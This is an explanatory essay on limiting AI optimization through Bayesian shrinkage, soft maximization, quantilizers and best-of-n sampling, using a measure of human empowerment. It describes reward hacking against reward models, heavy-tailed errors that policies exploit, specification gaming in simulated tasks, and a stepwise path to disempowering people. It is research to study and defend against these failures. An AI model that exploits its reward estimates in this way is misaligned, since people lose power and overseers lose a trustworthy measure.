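A rough prior is enough for some decisions. If A and B share a prior with a mean of 0, the AI prefers A whenever the prior's spread is below about 4.1 bits. A spread that wide would make it ordinary for an action to multiply or divide someone's attainable goals by 17. An AI that used no prior and ranked actions by their raw estimates would in effect treat even larger changes as ordinary.

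The most direct source would be records of past interventions that show both the predicted and actual results. Christian Smith (2019), in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, accepts that the Bayesian correction may be excellent for organizations with plenty of such data. Smith spent about two and a half years at the charity evaluator GiveWell, mostly as the main person responsible for its cost-effectiveness models, and found that the data usually don't exist. Few programs have rigorous measurements of their impact, and few funders write down explicit predictions.

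Senn (2012), in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*, also estimates that replacing an assumed normal prior for drug effects with an empirical one would take dozens of true effects, and perhaps thousands. Drug researchers at least measure the effects of drugs, but nobody has recorded how many bits of power people gained from a new road or a training course. An AI would have to infer these gains from data such as income and travel, using the same world model whose errors it is trying to correct.

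Without data, people fall back on assumptions. Christian Smith criticizes the assumption that all outcomes are equally likely, because "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution." His example is a vitamin program that gives three times the dose tested in research. It would be better to ask someone who knows about vitamins than to assume that the benefit is equally likely to rise more or less than in proportion to the dose.

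Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, prefers an intuitive prior, because intuition draws on far more experience than anyone can write into a formula. Christian Smith answers that this is sensible judgment but not a Bayesian calculation, since anyone who really had a prior could plot it and do the arithmetic. He recommends evaluating an option with several models and favoring projects whose results come quickly enough to test the models.

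His criticism is convincing as a warning against trusting the corrected numbers, but weaker as an argument against shrinking estimates at all. An AI has to compare A and B somehow, and if very large effects are rare, a crude prior that lowers B is better than none. Karnofsky's intuitive method is also hard to transfer to an AI, because the designers would need to check whether the AI's intuitions about human power were any good.

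Heitzig and Potham (2025) suggest a more limited prior, over the parameters of human behavior. They propose that an AI unsure how reliably people choose should average over the plausible values. They calculate that if people make mistakes 0.1% to 5% of the time, the reliability b lies between about 3 and 7. This prior is easier to justify than one over effects on power, because researchers can observe how often people make mistakes.

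But the range is wide. In the example where the AI chooses how many options to offer, the best number is 19 if b is 3 and about 1,100 if b is 7. If the AI treats all values in between as equally likely and averages the person's capability over them, it offers about 310 options. A person whose b is actually 3 then has 0.2 bits of power instead of the 2.4 they would have with 19. The AI can do better by updating its beliefs about b as it watches that person choose.

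Heitzig and Potham (2026) also mention a prior over goals that would change as the AI learned what people want. This prior could give less weight to the 16 car colors in the earlier example. But the AI would then no longer be ignorant of people's goals, and if it learned quickly, it would become an ordinary assistant that tries to give people what it thinks they want.

### Why the prior is weakest for novel actions

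To set a prior for an action, the AI has to choose a reference class, which is the group of past actions it counts as similar. The choice is easy for car repairs, and the AI could find thousands of cases. Reorganizing a town's transport in an untried way might belong with new bus networks, large public reforms or plans designed by AI systems. These classes could have very different average effects, and the last one has hardly any cases.

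The choice of class can decide the outcome, even with B's estimate fixed at 3 bits. If novel actions have a wider prior than familiar ones, with a standard deviation above about 3.2 bits, B overtakes A again. If they have the same spread as familiar actions but reduce human power by 1 bit on average, B's posterior mean is −0.6 bits and the AI should prefer doing nothing to B.

Good data on similar cases aren't always enough to correct an estimate. GiveWell's argument for treating intestinal worms rests on follow-ups to a single study, and Christian Smith points out that people in that study had much heavier infections than is typical today. The treatment was the same and only the circumstances had changed, but a far-reaching action itself changes the circumstances. After a town rebuilds its transport, for example, people may move house, change jobs and give up their cars, which would make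 records from before the change a poorer guide to what they can attain.

The formula also gives the prior the most weight where the AI has the least basis for choosing it. With τ at 1 bit, A's posterior mean depends 80% on the estimate and 20% on the prior mean, while B's depends 10% on the estimate and 90% on the prior mean. *AISC team report* describes the same difficulty for optimization in general, where the best-looking actions usually lie far from the cases designers have data on, so the agent has to rely heavily on prior information about how trustworthy its estimates are. If that information is wrong, the AI may reject a good transport system or build a bad one, and more data on car repairs will not help it tell which mistake it is making.

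## Soft maximization

Shrinkage requires a prior, and the AI has little to base one on when an action is novel. Heitzig and Potham's safeguard avoids this problem by having the AI choose actions at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely to be chosen.

### The rule and the reasons for it

In the 2026 paper, the probability of an action is proportional to

2^(βQ),

where Q is the action's score in bits and β is the degree of maximization. Each extra bit of score multiplies the probability by 2^β, which is 2 at β = 1 and 32 at β = 5. The 2025 paper writes the rule as a power law of a score without the logarithm, but this gives the same probabilities, so the gridworld's final β of 5 is on the same scale.

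The rule also keeps far-future harm from losing weight in the decision. If people have to wait one step longer for everything, all scores fall by the same amount, and the ratios between the probabilities stay the same.

Heitzig and Potham give several reasons for a finite β. Random choices let the AI explore, which can improve its world model. They also make learning more stable. What people can attain depends on what the AI will do, and an AI that always took the top action could change its behavior completely after a tiny change in one estimate, whereas with a finite β its behavior changes gradually.

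The remaining reason is a trade-off between two risks. Heitzig and Potham say that a low β raises the risk that the AI takes actions it has itself scored as disempowering, while a high β raises the risk that it takes actions that only "seem" empowering because of errors in the world model or gaps in the measure. The optimizer's curse predicts the second risk, though they don't use the term. They don't calculate how much protection a given β provides.

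### Softening the choice between three actions

The table applies the rule to the choice between repairing the car (A, estimated at 2 bits), reorganizing transport (B, 3 bits) and doing nothing (C, 0 bits). The last column uses the posterior means from the shrinkage example (1.6 bits for A and 0.3 for B) as the true averages.

| β | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Average true gain (bits) |
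|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 34% | 49% | 17% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 31% | 62% | 8% | 0.68 |
| 5 | 3% | 97% | 0.003% | 0.34 |
| infinity | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.30 |

A lower β helps here only because the AI chooses B less often. Softening never reverses a ranking, so the overestimated action remains the most likely choice at every β above zero. The probability of choosing A peaks at 35%, when β is 1/3. The best average gain is 0.70 bits, less than half of the 1.6 bits the AI would get by shrinking its estimates and then taking the top action.

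The AI can combine the two remedies by applying the rule to the posterior means. With β = 1, it then chooses A with a 58% chance, B with 23% and C with 19%. A higher β favors A even more, so an AI that trusts its prior has less reason to keep β low.

### Gain and disappointment among many actions

Suppose there are many actions, whose true values μ are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation τ, and whose errors are independent of the true values and normal with standard deviation σ. Let b = β × ln 2, so that 2^(βQ) = e^(bQ). An action's score Q is its true value plus its error, so the rule multiplies its probability by e^(bμ) and e^(b × error).

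Before the choice, the density of true values is proportional to exp(−μ²/2τ²). Multiplying it by e^(bμ) gives

exp(−μ²/2τ² + bμ) = constant × exp(−(μ − bτ²)²/2τ²).

This is the same bell curve moved up by bτ². The errors move up by bσ² for the same reason. The average results are therefore

true gain = β ln 2 × τ²
expected disappointment = β ln 2 × σ².

Halving β halves both the real part of the chosen action's estimate and the error in it. The real share stays at τ²/(τ² + σ²) for every β, the same fraction that the shrinkage formula keeps. The table shows approximate averages for 1,000 actions when τ and σ are both one bit.

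| β | Estimate of the chosen action (bits) | True gain (bits) | Disappointment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| infinity | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

Under these assumptions, a finite β only reduces people's power. The gap between forecast and result shrinks because the AI chooses actions with lower estimates on average. It would do best to take the action with the highest estimate and discount the forecast. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, find the same kind of loss in choices between a right and a wrong answer. Suppose the model's log-odds in favor of the right answer are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. By their formulas, always taking the favored answer is right 84% of the time, while drawing answers in proportion to the model's probabilities is right only about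 70% of the time.

The formulas for gain and disappointment hold only up to a point, because the AI can't choose an estimate higher than the highest on its list. With n actions, the rule starts to behave like full maximization once β ln 2 exceeds roughly

√(2 ln n) / √(τ² + σ²).

For the 1,000 actions in the table, this happens at a β of about 3.8 when σ is 1 bit and 1.7 when σ is 3 bits. With σ at 1 bit, an AI with β = 5 gets roughly nine tenths of both the gain and the disappointment of full maximization. Softness is most needed when estimates are noisy, but a β that is soft when they are precise can amount to full maximization when they are noisy.

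### Where a lower β gives people more power

The case for softening therefore depends on situations where those assumptions fail, such as when some estimates are much noisier than others. In the earlier example of a million plans that change nobody's power, 1,000 unusual plans have errors of 3 bits and the rest have errors of half a bit. Full maximization almost always picks an unusual plan. At β = 1, the AI picks an unusual plan less than 1% of the time, because the 999,000 ordinary plans together have far more weight. At β = 2, it picks one roughly half of the time, and at β = 3 nearly always.

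So softening defends well against exploits that are rare on the list, provided β is low enough, but it does much less if they are common. In the earlier example of a transport system with 1 to 1,000 destinations, passengers can't cope with more than ten, but the AI's estimate keeps rising with the number of destinations. At β = 1, the AI offers more than 100 destinations 99% of the time. Even a uniform choice would do so 90% of the time.

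Softening also helps when actions are overrated because they are harmful, as with the plan that drained the groundwater. If errors and true values have covariance c, the true gain becomes β ln 2 × (τ² + c). If τ is 1 bit, σ is 3 bits and the correlation between errors and true values is −0.5, then c is −1.5. At β = 1, the chosen action's estimate is 4.9 bits on average, but people lose an average of 0.35 bits. The loss grows with β, so the best β is zero.

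Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove a similar formula for an agent that accepts only options with estimates above a rising threshold. For normal distributions, the true value keeps rising with the threshold, even when errors depend on the true value. But they guarantee that τ² + c is positive by assuming that true values vary more than errors do, which may not hold for an AI comparing untried plans.

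The best measurements of soft selection come from language models. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n responses, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) replaces the last step with a random draw in which a response's probability grows exponentially with its score. This is Heitzig and Potham's rule applied to a sample of n options.

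In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) compared this method with ordinary best-of-n. They first took 60,000 responses to one prompt and defined a true reward that agreed with the reward model except among its highest-scoring responses, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. Even when this reversal affected only the top 5% of responses, soft selection with the best β achieved a true reward 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

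In a more realistic test, they treated an established reward model's scores as the true reward and trained much smaller models to imitate its preferences, in some runs with a quarter of the training labels wrong. Each small model then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In runs where the small model could be exploited, the true reward of best-of-n rose with n, peaked and then fell. Soft selection with a well-chosen β reached the same peak and avoided the decline. When the small model always disagreed with the true reward, the best β was zero.

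Khalaf and colleagues also prove that, for a broad class of such methods, the true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. For soft selection, this is the β at which the true reward and the score have zero covariance, with each option weighted by the AI's probability of choosing it. Raising β increases the expected true reward as long as this covariance is positive. With independent normal errors it is always positive, so the true reward has no peak. The experiments show that a peak can occur with real reward models, though the models were small and the AI only chose among finished texts.

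How well hard selection performs also depends on the measure. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object that earlier theory judged methods by expected true reward, even though developers train and test reward models on pairwise comparisons. They show that earlier alternatives to best-of-n are suboptimal when judged by win rate, which is how often a response wins such a comparison. They still find that best-of-n is open to exploitation, and they propose a variant that provably isn't. But win rate is a poor measure when the goal is human power, because it counts a slight loss the same as a ruinous one.

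### Heavy-tailed errors

Extreme errors are very rare when errors are normally distributed, which also favors softening. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examine what happens when extreme errors are more common. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to get high scores from a reward model while penalizing it for departing from a reference policy, usually the model before this training. The penalty is the KL divergence, which is the average, over the choices the new policy makes, of the logarithm of how many times as likely each choice is under the new policy as under the reference policy.

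Heitzig and Potham's rule also solves a problem of balancing reward against KL divergence from a reference policy. As Wang and colleagues explain, the optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward. If the reference policy chooses uniformly among the listed actions, the result is soft maximization, and a weaker KL penalty corresponds to a higher β.

Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can stay arbitrarily close to the reference and still get an arbitrarily high estimated reward, with no more true value than the reference. It does this by occasionally choosing actions with enormous errors. Suppose the chance that an error exceeds t bits is 1/t³. A policy could act like the reference 99% of the time and otherwise pick actions with errors above 1,000 bits. Its average estimate would rise by at least 10 bits, with a KL divergence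 of only about 0.2 bits. If it picked actions with errors above 100,000 bits once in 10,000 choices, the estimate would still rise by at least 10 bits, and the divergence would fall below 0.004 bits. With normal errors of one bit, the first policy would have a divergence of about 7,200 bits, so the penalty would rule it out.

Under soft maximization, a longer list of actions can make a fixed β more dangerous. With normal errors, the β at which the rule turns into full maximization rises slowly with the number of actions. If the chance of an error above t bits is instead 1/t², the largest error among 10,000 actions is around 100 bits, and the action with that error dominates the choice once β exceeds about 0.13. Among a million actions, the largest error is around 1,000 bits, and a β of 0.02 is enough.

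The theorem shows that bad policies with high estimates exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of about 19 bits and a negligible gain in score. They warn that they searched only a tiny part of the possible texts and that future reward models may differ.

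With light-tailed errors that are independent of true value, they prove that weakening the penalty can raise true value without limit. This can fail if the errors aren't independent. In one of their examples, errors are normal and average zero at every level of true value, but only middling options have any error. Stricter selection then picks middling options that were overestimated by chance instead of excellent ones. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a worse case, with heavy-tailed errors that tend to be larger where the true value is lower. As the threshold rises, the true value of the selected options falls below the average and toward zero, its minimum. A lighter tail isn't always safer, because true value falls faster in this case when the tail is somewhat lighter.

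Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, respond to the theorem by replacing the KL divergence penalty with Rényi divergence, which grows much faster when a policy makes a rare choice far more common. In the example with 1/t³, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 17 bits for the first policy and 23 for the second, so the penalty for the trick increases as the errors get larger. The best policy under a limit of this kind raises an action's probability linearly with its score, whereas soft maximization raises it exponentially.

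Zhang and colleagues prove that such a limit keeps the estimated reward finite for heavy-tailed errors whose chance of exceeding t falls roughly as exp(−t^θ), with θ below 1. In their experiments, estimated and true reward also agreed more closely under this limit than under a KL penalty. But limiting how far estimates can inflate doesn't by itself ensure that people gain anything.

Errors of 1,000 bits are impossible in most versions of the Heitzig–Potham measure, because no capability C can exceed 1. This limits individual power to the base-2 logarithm of the number of goals, which is about 20 bits for a million goals. Kwa and colleagues name a bounded reward as one way to prevent the catastrophe. The later formulas add further protection. If two people have 1 and 5 bits and ξ is 1, P can't rise above 5 however much the AI overrates the weaker person. And if an action has a 50% chance of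 leading to a wildly overrated state, its score Q rises by at most one bit, because the other half of the outcomes limits it.

These limits stop an extreme error about one person or one outcome. They do little against a mistake that affects everyone in every predicted future, such as wrongly believing that a new transport system will work. An error of 10 or 15 bits is well within the bound but still large enough to dominate a choice at β = 1. Nobody appears to have measured how the errors in estimates of human power are distributed.

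### What random choice costs

An AI that chooses at random will sometimes take actions it correctly expects to be harmful. If it had a fourth action that it knew would reduce the person's power by 3 bits, it would take that action about 1% of the time at β = 1. If it faced the same choice every day, it would have a 62% chance of taking that action at least once in 100 days.

Repetition weakens the protection against B in the same way. At β = 0.5, the AI has only a 49% chance of reorganizing transport in a single choice, but if it chooses again each day and can't undo the change, there is a 96% chance that it will have done so by the fifth day. Softening then mostly delays an irreversible mistake, and a programmer who has the AI choose hourly instead of daily shortens the delay.

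The probabilities also depend on how someone lists the actions. If the list contains ten ways to repair the car, each estimated at 2 bits, the AI repairs the car 82% of the time at β = 1, up from 31%. If it contains ten timetables for the new transport system instead, the AI reorganizes transport 94% of the time. The actions themselves haven't changed, but the rule implicitly starts from a uniform choice over the list, and someone has to decide what goes on it.

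This is a serious problem when most of an AI's possible actions are harmful, which seems likely if it has a wide range of actions. With 1,000 actions that each reduce human power by 3 bits, the AI would take one of them 91% of the time at β = 1. At β = 5 it would almost never take one, but it would choose B 97% of the time. No single β protects against both the known harm and the overestimated benefit.

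### Planning with one β and acting with another

The supplement to the 2025 paper contains an example in which the AI's randomness is dangerous. A robot can open a series of boxes of switches, and each switch controls some aspect of the world. Fewer than half of the switches in each box have labels a person can read. The robot gives the person those switches, because they increase the person's power, and keeps the rest, because handing them over would only delay opening the next box.

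Now suppose that some of the switches the robot keeps would destroy the world. Since β is finite, the robot flips one with some small probability. If later boxes contain a larger share of such switches, the robot should eventually stop opening boxes. A robot with a lower β should stop earlier because it expects to make more mistakes, but it is also more likely to open the next box by mistake.

Heitzig and Potham therefore suggest that the robot could calculate its scores as if it would act clumsily, with a small β, and then act more carefully, with a larger one. They don't develop the proposal, but a simplified numerical example shows its effect.

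Suppose opening a box gives the person one more bit of power and gives the robot ten dangerous switches. The robot then either leaves the switches alone or flips one, which would leave the person 4 bits worse off than at the start. Only the person's final power counts. If the robot plans with β = 1, it expects to flip a switch with probability 24%, so opening the box scores −2.1 bits, compared with zero for leaving it closed.

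| β for planning | β for acting | Chance of opening the box | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 19% | 4.6% |
| 1 | 5 | 0.08% | less than one in a billion |
| 5 | 5 | 97% | about 3 in 10 million |

The mixed version is by far the safest, but the person almost never gets the extra bit, which a robot acting with β = 5 could have provided at very little risk. The robot's forecast of its own behavior is also deliberately wrong, which could distort other decisions, for example by making the robot underestimate how much people can rely on its help.

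The proposal addresses accidents, not overestimates. Suppose the world model wrongly rates one of the ten switches as one bit better than leaving them all alone. Planning with a small β then reveals no danger in that switch, and acting with a larger β makes the optimizer's curse worse. Once the robot has the box, it flips that switch 61% of the time with β = 1 and 97% of the time with β = 5.

### Setting β without knowing the errors

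If the AI knew how large its errors were, it could shrink its estimates, and a low β would be less necessary. A method for setting β is therefore mainly useful when the AI doesn't know this. Heitzig and Potham raise β on a fixed schedule during training, which helps the robot learn but isn't based on evidence about its errors.

HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, finds the β at which the true reward peaks. It needs a sample of options with both scores and true rewards, but only once. Wang and colleagues also tune their weights on a small sample with known true rewards. They note that the best weight can be zero, negative if the scores are misleading enough, or unlimited if hard selection is best. A designer who assumes that some moderate β is right could therefore set it too high or too low.

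For human power, such a sample is as hard to get as calibration data, although developers could compute true power in simulations. The peak also depends on how reliable the highest scores are, and a small sample contains few of those. A β tuned on car repairs may be far too high for transport systems.

One thing the AI does know is how widely its own estimates vary. Their standard deviation is √(τ² + σ²), which is the quantity in the formula for the limit, so the AI can tell whether a given β amounts to full maximization without knowing how much of the variation is error. It can also limit its disappointment on the assumption that all of the variation is error. To keep the expected disappointment below d bits, it needs

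β ≤ d / (ln 2 × variance of the estimates).

If the estimates have a standard deviation of 2 bits and the designers accept a disappointment of one bit, β must be at most 0.36. The AI would have to recalculate this limit for each list of actions, since a fixed β is too high for some lists and needlessly low for others. The limit assumes a long list and normal errors that are independent of the true values, so it fails when the errors have heavy tails or when actions are overrated because they do harm. It also doesn't account for how many of the listed actions are harmful, and a β as low as 0.36 makes the AI choose harmful ones often.

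## Quantilization and other limits on how far to optimize

A low β makes an overrated action less likely, but it doesn't cap the action's probability. At β = 1, an overestimate of 20 bits multiplies an action's weight by 2²⁰, or about a million. In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor proposed a rule that does set a cap.

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as a careful human, would take each action. It ranks the actions by the AI's estimates, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution and draws an action at random from that part. With q = 0.1, it acts as the human would in the tenth of the human's decisions that the AI rates highest. With q = 1, it imitates the human. As q approaches zero, it takes the highest-rated action that the human has any chance of taking.

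### The guarantee

Let D(a) be the probability that the human takes action a, and S(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. For actions in the top fraction, S(a) is D(a)/q, and for the rest it is zero. An action on the boundary gets whatever probability is left over. So S(a) is never more than D(a)/q, as Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, also proves for the boundary case. If each action has a cost c(a) that is never negative, it follows that

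Σ S(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a).

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the human's. The proof doesn't use the AI's estimates, so this bound holds however wrong they are. It also holds for costs that the AI's measure of power leaves out.

Suppose a careful human would take a certain disempowering action once in a million decisions. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer takes it at most once in 10,000 decisions, even if the AI believes it is the best action available. A soft maximizer with β = 1 that started from the same human probabilities, overrated that action by 20 bits and correctly rated all others at zero would take it 51% of the time.

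Quantilizing achieves the highest average estimate of any rule that gives each action a probability of at most D(a)/q, because it gives actions their maximum probability from the top of the ranking down until the total reaches 1. Carey explains this in *When to use quantilization*. A rule that exceeds the cap for even one action has a weaker guarantee, because all the harm might come from that action.

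The theorem also applies to Heitzig and Potham's measure, because 2^(−L) measures disempowerment and can't be negative. If the AI and the human differ in only one decision, the quantilizer's true L is therefore at most log₂(1/q) bits lower than the human's. That is 3.3 bits for q = 0.1 and 6.6 bits for q = 0.01. For a single person, 6.6 bits is the difference between 100 attainable goals and one, so this form of the guarantee is weak. The guarantee is strongest for disasters that the human almost never causes.

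In the running example, suppose a careful human would repair the car (A) in 30% of decisions, reorganize transport (B) in 0.1% and otherwise do nothing (C). The last column again uses the posterior means from the shrinkage example as the true averages.

| q | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Average true gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.1% | 69.9% | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 1% | 0% | 1.59 |
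| 0.01 | 90% | 10% | 0% | 1.47 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.30 |

With q = 0.1, the AI gains almost as much as it would by shrinking its estimates, and more than twice as much as it would by soft maximization with the best β. It needs no prior over effects on power, but relies instead on the human's reluctance to reorganize transport. If the human reorganized transport in 10% of decisions, the quantilizer with q = 0.1 would reorganize it every time.

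### Overrated actions within the top fraction

The cap limits how often the AI can take any one action, but the AI still ranks actions by estimate, so the top fraction contains too many overestimates. If true effects and errors both have a standard deviation of one bit, the top 10% of actions have an average estimate of 2.5 bits and an average true effect of 1.2. For the top 1%, the figures are 3.8 and 1.9. On average, half of the estimate is error, the same share as under full or soft maximization. In this case the designers don't need the protection quantilizing offers, and it leaves people with less power than taking the top action would.

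The theorem puts a loose upper bound on the expected disappointment. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one bit, the average overestimate across the base distribution is 0.4 bits, counting underestimates as zero. With q = 0.1, the bound is ten times that, or 4 bits, while the actual expected disappointment is 1.2 bits.

A small q does more damage when the highest estimates are mostly mistakes. In an earlier example, the errors usually had a standard deviation of half a bit, but in 5% of cases the calculation failed and the standard deviation was 10 bits. If the human is equally likely to take any of the actions, those chosen by a quantilizer with q = 0.1 have an average estimate of 3.6 bits and an average true value of 1.3 bits. With q = 0.01, the average estimate rises to 14 bits and the average true value falls to 0.14 bits, because nearly all the estimates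 in the top 1% come from failed calculations.

A reader's comment under *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests leaving out the top and sampling from, say, the 85th to the 95th percentile. In the example with failed calculations, this gains 1.25 bits, slightly less than sampling from the top 10%. Leaving out only the top 2% and sampling from the next 8% raises the gain to about 1.6 bits, but slightly loosens the cap on an action's probability, from 10 to 12.5 times the human's. Both versions require knowing where the failed calculations begin, and a quantilizer is attractive mainly because it doesn't require this. With normal errors, cutting off the top would only discard the best actions.

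### Whose conduct the AI starts from

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, warns that a quantilizer depends strongly on its base distribution. A careful mechanic's conduct is a reasonable base distribution for a decision that affects one person's car. For decisions that affect the power of thousands of people, the natural choice is the ordinary conduct of officials, company managers or engineers, which already disempowers some people.

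Suppose officials who plan reservoirs overlook some of the valley's residents in 2% of their decisions. With q = 0.01, the bound is 200%, so the theorem doesn't rule out the AI overlooking them every time. It may well do so, since an AI that relies on the officials' maps will miss the same residents, and a plan that harms only people missing from the maps looks better than one that harms people the maps include. The same thing happens with the ten farm plans, one of which drains the groundwater. If the human would choose each plan equally often, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 always drains the groundwater. With q = 0.5 it does so 20% of the time, and plain imitation does so 10% of the time.

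Designers could choose a more careful base distribution, for example one that copies only decisions that the affected people later approved. That would leave fewer decisions to learn from, and estimating the rate of rare harms takes many. To be 95% confident that a person takes a disempowering action no more than once in a million decisions, an observer would have to watch about three million decisions without seeing one. If a learned imitation of the human wrongly gave the action a probability of one in 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could take it 1% of the time. Designers therefore need to know how often people take disempowering actions, even though they don't need to know how large the AI's errors about power are.

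The cap applies to good actions too. If a careful human would come up with an excellent transport plan once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 carries it out at most once in 10,000. To carry it out half the time, q would have to be two in a million or less, and the theorem would then allow an equally rare disaster to happen half the time. At any q, the quantilizer cannot take an action that the human would never take. This is safe, but it rules out much of what people might want from an AI more capable than they are.

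Ordinary conduct may also do good that the AI can't detect. Suppose social workers spend much of their time visiting isolated people, who gain confidence and attain more of their goals, but the AI's world model gives these visits no value. A quantilizer drops the visits because they rank low. The simple guarantee covers only hidden harms, and Carey extends it to hidden benefits. If hidden benefits can reach b bits, the guaranteed minimum falls by b × (1 − q)/q, or 9 bits when b is 1 and q is 0.1. If hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee. If only the harms are limited, either imitation or full maximization has a better guarantee than a quantilizer.

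The reader who suggested leaving out the top actions also asks, in the same comment under *Explained simply quantilizers*, whether an AI could create thousands of variants of one dangerous action. The reader's children do something similar when they earn points for trying new foods and argue about which small changes make a food new. Variants don't make the action more likely if they share the probability that the human would give to the original. Ten timetables for the transport system that together have a probability of 0.1% are no more likely than one, whereas under soft maximization they raised the chance of reorganizing transport to 94%. But if the AI writes its own list of proposals and treats every entry as equally likely, adding variants does make the action more likely.

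### Many decisions in a row

The one-in-10,000 bound in the example applies to a single decision. Over 1,000 decisions, the chance of at least one disempowering action can be as high as 10%, compared with 0.1% for the human. An AI that decides once a second makes 10,000 decisions in under three hours, by which point the bound has reached 100% and no longer limits the risk. To keep the total risk fixed as the number of decisions grows, the designers have to raise q toward 1, which turns the AI into an imitator of the human.

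The guarantee weakens much faster when the harm takes several steps. Suppose people lose control of an institution only if someone hands ten particular responsibilities to the AI one after another, and a careful human would make each handover 5% of the time. The human would make all ten about once in ten trillion attempts. An AI that quantilizes each step with q = 0.1 can make each handover up to 50% of the time, and all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. With q = 0.05, it can make all ten with certainty, even though each step looks like something a careful person might do.

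The AI could instead quantilize once over complete plans, so that no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. At q = 0.01, the ten handovers together would then have a probability of at most one in 100 billion. But this leaves the AI little room to optimize, because choosing from the top 1% of a person's ten-year plans provides only 6.6 bits of selection for all the decisions in those ten years. SatisfIA, a research project on AI agents that don't maximize, also points out that the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of states, so no program could search a large share of them.

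A compromise is to limit how much more often the AI may enter any state than the human would. If harm adds up over time, a program can find the best policy under this limit in time polynomial in the size of the world model. That is practical for a gridworld, but a realistic model of a town has far too many states to list.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies quantilizers that act repeatedly and observe a faulty reward. According to Carey, it does so for ergodic problems, in which no mistake permanently closes off part of the world. Results of this kind therefore don't cover mistakes that cause a permanent loss of power. The paper also leaves open how an agent could adjust its own threshold as it learns.

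### Tests, and a close relative in current use

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the program's score measured something other than what the designer wanted. In one task, a car between two hills was supposed to reach the finish line quickly, but its score depended on how far to the right it was. A program that maximized the score stayed on the right-hand hill. In the second task, a robot that was supposed to hop forward was scored for leaning forward, and the maximizer fell over. In the third, a pinball program trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it kept scoring.

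The quantilizers learned by imitating only the highest-scoring of several hundred or several thousand human attempts. They did better than the maximizer on all three tasks, but only the hopping-robot quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly did better than an imitator of all the attempts. On the car and pinball tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator, even though pinball was the only task where the theorem applied. The experiment shows that staying close to human behavior helps when the score is badly wrong, but it provides little evidence that selecting the best-scoring human behavior helps further.

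No system from 2025 or 2026 seems to be called a quantilizer, and *Quantilization*, LessWrong's reference page, describes it as more of a theoretical tool than something engineers could build. A comment on Forethought's newsletter calls how to train one an open problem. Yet best-of-n sampling, which developers use widely, has almost the same guarantee. It can return a response only if that response is among the n samples, and the chance of this is at most n times the response's probability under the original model. So best-of-100 has the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 0.01, though its chosen responses have slightly lower estimates on average. For example, with normally distributed estimates, the best of ten averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, while the top 10% average 1.75.

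The results on best-of-n are therefore evidence about quantilizers too. Khalaf and colleagues found that the true reward of best-of-n can rise, peak and fall as n grows, and they call the peak the hacking threshold. A quantilizer's q probably has a similar optimum, but the theorem doesn't help to find it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains the weakness of best-of-n by noting that a reward model may be accurate only for typical responses, and proposes pessimistic scores as a remedy.

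*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds the same problem in models that control robots from images and written instructions. As n increased, more of the selected actions had scores that were too high. With n fixed at 75, the researchers tried soft selection with four values of β, in 60 cases with ten repetitions each. This helped modestly, but no single β was best for both completing the task safely and avoiding violations under every type of error. At n = 75, selection can make an action at most 75 times as likely as it was before, and this cap evidently still allowed many overestimated actions to be selected.

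Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) doubts that developers gain much by quantilizing the output of a model trained to imitate people. Drawing from the top thousandth takes about 1,000 samples per decision and provides only 10 bits of selection, and Jermyn expects developers to gain more from a larger model with more training. Developers could instead ask the model to imitate an exceptionally capable person. But then the theorem no longer compares the AI with ordinary people, and the model may imitate a deceptive agent that only appears capable and helpful. The extra sampling would matter less for a few important decisions. The problems with imitating an exceptional person are more serious, because the guarantee is only as good as the base distribution.

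### Aiming for a target

Another way to avoid maximizing is to give the AI a target. SatisfIA, which Heitzig helped to start, studies "aspiration-based" agents, which try to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a given number. Satisficing, by contrast, accepts any result above a minimum, so the agent may still maximize. MIRI mentions a related worry that building a maximizer can be a very effective way for a satisficer to reach its minimum.

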